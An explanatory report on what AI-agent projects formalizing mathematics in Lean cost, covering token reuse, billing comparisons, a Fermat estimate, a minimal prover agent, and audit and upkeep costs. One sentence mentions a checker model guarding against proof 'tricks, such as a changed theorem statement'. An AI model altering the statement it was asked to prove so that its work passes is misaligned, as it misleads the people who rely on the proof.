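The textbook agents read 83 billion tokens and wrote only 0.56 billion, because a language model normally processes the whole conversation again at every turn. If each turn adds m tokens and the conversation lasts T turns, the model processes

m + 2m + … + Tm = mT(T + 1)/2

tokens in total. The average run lasted about 55 turns, which gives 1,540m tokens for a conversation only 55m tokens long. On average, the model processed each token 28 times.

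At full price, the project would have cost $430,000. AI companies charge less for text cached from the previous turn, but the project's logs don't show how often this happened. Gloeckle and colleagues assumed that every repeat reading cost a tenth of the normal price and storing each token cost twice the normal price. Under these assumptions, the input cost falls from $416,000 to about $86,000, and the output adds $14,000.

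The calculation treats all runs as equally long, although maintainers averaged 126 turns and engineering reviewers 13. Applying the formula to each role separately gives a total of about $91,000, so this simplification matters little. The assumption about the cache matters more, because an agent that waited in the queue for over an hour might have been charged full price again.

### Why $400 and $100,000 are not comparable

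Chen and colleagues compare the textbook with four projects that people completed on Prove2Me in the summer of 2026.

| Project | Lines | Agents | Days | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic combinatorics textbook | 130,000 | 30,000 runs | 7 | $100,000, metered |
| *Bandit Algorithms*, a textbook | 151,000 | 6 | 13 | $400, flat rate |
| A paper on completing matrices from partial data | 81,000 | 9 | 16 | $600, flat rate |
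| A theorem in complexity theory | 55,000 | 3 | 8 | $400, flat rate |
| *Introduction to Linear Optimization*, a textbook | 17,000 | 4 | 7 | $200, flat rate |

By these figures, a line of the combinatorics book cost 77 cents and a line of *Bandit Algorithms* about a quarter of a cent, a ratio of nearly 300. But the $400 is the price of two people's subscriptions at about $200 a month. Within the subscriptions' limits, it doesn't depend on how many tokens their agents used, while the $100,000 estimate rises with token use.

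The agent counts also measure different things. The 30,000 runs were separate conversations, many of them short reviews, whereas six agents shared 13 days of work on *Bandit Algorithms*.

Many projects pay for some of their usage through metered charges and the rest through subscriptions. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) reports a total of $20,206, but counts OpenAI's Codex agent as free because it ran on a subscription. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), which formalizes a test for polynomials used in quantum complexity theory, reports $10,182 in metered charges. Its agents used at least 30.1 billion tokens in all, which would cost about $36,000 at the combinatorics project's average price per token.

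Token counts are a better basis for comparison. Chen and colleagues don't give them for their four projects, but the Fermat agents also worked on Prove2Me, and there is a record of their output. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) provides another case, from a field that Mathlib barely covers.

| Project | Lines | Output tokens | Output tokens per line | Input tokens per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
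| Combinatorics textbook | 130,000 | 561 million | 4,300 | 148 |
| Polynomial test | 126,367 | 86 million | 680 | 351 |
| Numerical analysis | 59,340 | 33 million | 560 | 173 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, without boilerplate | 10.5 million | 6 billion | 570 | not published |

The combinatorics agents wrote about seven and a half times as many tokens per line as the Fermat agents. This is far less than the 300-fold gap in reported cost, so most of that gap probably comes from billing. Prove2Me can't fully explain the rest, because the polynomial and numerical projects had similar figures without it. The aborted runs account for a factor of about two. Better models may account for much of what remains, since the Prove2Me projects used models released after Opus 4.5.

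Lines are also an imperfect unit because about a fifth of those in the Fermat proof files are word-for-word copies of declarations elsewhere in the project, which makes the cost per line look lower. Separating the platform's effect from the models' would require an experiment that runs the same model in different harnesses, which Chen and colleagues leave to future work.

Personal subscription plans can still be enough to formalize substantial mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a small experiment in which agents on three personal plans took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem through Prove2Me. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

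### An estimate for Fermat's Last Theorem

The Fermat agents produced six billion output tokens, about 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof. Anthropic describes the internal model they ran on as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, which cost $50 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. At that price, the output would cost an outside customer $300,000, or about $10 per theorem. At Fable 5.2's price of $40, it would cost $240,000.

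This estimate leaves out the input tokens, which could easily cost more than the output. In the combinatorics project, output made up only 14% of the estimated bill. If the same share held for Fermat, the total would be about $2.1 million. Anthropic hasn't published the input count, so the true figure could be well above or below that. Input is also getting cheaper, since reading a cached token with Fable 5.2 costs a fortieth of the normal input price, compared with the tenth that Gloeckle and colleagues assumed.

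Earlier projects relied mainly on human labor. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, volunteers took about eighteen months to formalize a theorem by the mathematician Peter Scholze. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took roughly 20 person-years of proof work in the 2000s, or $3 million at $150,000 per person-year. Even the higher estimate for Fermat is therefore no more than a large verification project has cost before, and the agents finished in 11 days.

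### A much simpler agent

A system of many agents isn't always the economical choice. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes AxProverBase, a system built to find out which parts of a proving system matter. A model proposes a proof and Lean tries to compile it. If the proof doesn't compile, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to 50 times. If it does, a second model checks for tricks, such as a changed theorem statement. After each failure, the proposing model updates its short notes on what it has learned.

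The researchers added these parts one at a time and tested each version on 100 university competition problems. Without feedback, the model solved only about 5% of the problems, even with 20 separate attempts at each. Showing the model its errors and letting it revise the proof helped most, followed by giving it a memory of earlier attempts. Tools for searching Mathlib and the web helped less. When the model kept its own notes instead of receiving its last five attempts in full, it proved 7% more theorems at 20% lower cost.

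On the full PutnamBench benchmark, AxProverBase solved 54.7% of the problems. Hilbert, a much more elaborate system that recursively splits hard theorems into smaller goals, solved 55.9%. AxProverBase used an average of 4.2 million tokens per problem and Hilbert 1,880 million, a ratio of about 450. Elsewhere, Requena and colleagues put the difference at about a hundredfold for similar performance. By either figure, AxProverBase, the simpler design, uses far fewer tokens, although the comparison doesn't hold the underlying model fixed.

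Larger budgets can still improve results. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 87.9% of PutnamBench with a budget of ten days per problem on a specialized AI chip. AxProverBase cost an average of $12.60 per problem across all its benchmarks, including problems it failed to solve.

These benchmarks supply the formal statements, and their problems are independent, whereas agents formalizing a textbook have to agree on definitions and use each other's lemmas. For a single theorem with a fixed statement, a developer should probably try one agent with Lean's feedback first, and add more only if they solve problems that one agent can't.

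### What each kind of work costs

The price of a proof is only part of the cost of a result that other modules can rely on.

| Kind of work | Available figure |
|---|---|
| Writing specifications | about 26,000 lines for Signal's code, including the processor model |
| Finding proofs | less than 1 cent to $1,000 per theorem |
| Running the checker | 5 hours 52 minutes on 96 cores for Fermat |
| Human audit | several days of a specialist's time for one theorem |
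| Building missing libraries | about $100,000 for one textbook |
| Upkeep | individual repairs to 19% of Fermat's proof files after one Lean upgrade |

The cost of specifications is hard to estimate because projects rarely record it separately. The combinatorics logs list almost no tokens for sketchers, probably because detailed records for the first hours are missing. In the tensor-network project, proof writing and orchestration accounted for four-fifths of the spending, leaving about $4,000 for everything else. Token counts also exclude the time experts spent reviewing Signal's specifications.

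The cost of a proof depends mostly on how hard the theorem is. *VERITAS* (2026) reports spending less than one cent per theorem on a benchmark of 244 theorems, using small, cheap models. *Beyond the Library* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Claude Code solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, but one of them cost $1,000. The longest run took 34 hours. The average cost of proving easy theorems is therefore a poor guide to what the hardest lemma in a project will cost.

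Checking is usually the cheapest part, but it can require a large computer. Buzzard writes on his Xena Project blog that Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory for the Fermat proof after his own ran out of memory. If a machine like that rents for $10 an hour, a complete build costs about $60, compared with at least $300,000 for finding the proof. The build takes about 30 times as long as Mathlib's did on 96 cores, although the Fermat project has only about six times as many lines. A check that runs while agents work can also reduce the number of tasks they complete. In one test, Concordat's agent completed slightly fewer airline tasks.

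Human audit doesn't get cheaper when models do. *EconCSLib* (2026) contains formalizations of 24 economics and computer science papers, with 986,391 lines of Lean. The code compiles, and AI reviewers have judged the completed papers faithful. But no one who reads Lean has yet compared the main statements with the papers, the step its developers call the expensive part. Gloeckle and colleagues only spot-checked their textbook formalization. If a mathematician spent 15 minutes on each of its 340 targets, the audit would take 85 hours, or more than two working weeks, which is longer than the agents took to write the whole formalization.

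**Libraries.** Mathlib lacked most of the combinatorics book's content, so formalizing the book was also an investment in a library that later projects can build on. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that just stating most modern research theorems in Lean would require 1,000 to 10,000 formalized textbooks. At $100,000 each, those books would cost $100 million to $1 billion. The savings the researchers hope for would reduce this to between $10 million and $330 million. These totals assume that the books fit together, and the agents had trouble making even the parts of one book fit together.

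Duplicate definitions add to the upkeep. Agents working on three chapters wrote three separate definitions of an *N-partition*, a list of N whole numbers in which none is larger than the one before it. After somebody noticed, an agent wrote a shared definition, and two chapters switched to it. The third chapter had about 8,000 lines that relied on its own definition, so the agents kept that definition and proved it equivalent to the shared one.

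A map called the Bender–Knuth involution caused more trouble, because the book takes five pages to define it. In each row of a table, it swaps the number of k's with the number of (k + 1)'s, leaving certain matched pairs unchanged. For example, a row with three unmatched 4s and one unmatched 5 becomes a row with one unmatched 4 and three unmatched 5s. The agents defined the map twice, for different theorems, and both definitions were wrong. One ignored the matching, and the other changed the wrong entries.

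Agents proved some lemmas that happened to be true of the wrong definitions. Others were false under those definitions, and agents found counterexamples and filed issues but did not trace the problem through the rest of the project. Reviewers may have made this worse by resisting changes that would undo finished proofs. The researchers had to pause the run several times and start separate agents to investigate what was blocking the remaining targets.

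### Where a proof can save work

A proof can also reduce the work of making later changes. In an interview, de Moura stresses that anyone who relies on a Lean proof needs to trust only the kernel (Lorica, 2026, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*). This can speed up development, because an agent can rewrite a program without a person having to check the new version for errors the theorem rules out.

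Suppose an agent produces 20 faster versions of the Lean compression library. If a careful review of each version takes a day, people need 20 days to look for ones that lose data. With the round-trip theorem, the agent has to supply a new proof for each version, and Lean rejects any version whose proof fails. People can then simply measure the speed of those that pass.

The effort saved depends on how often the program changes and how long the specification stays the same. A compression library can keep one short theorem through hundreds of rewrites, so people write and audit it once for all of them. If the requirements change every week, people have to audit a new specification each time, and agents may have to replace many of the old proofs. None of the projects above measured this saving, so it is a plausible reason to use proofs, but it can't yet be compared with the effort they require.
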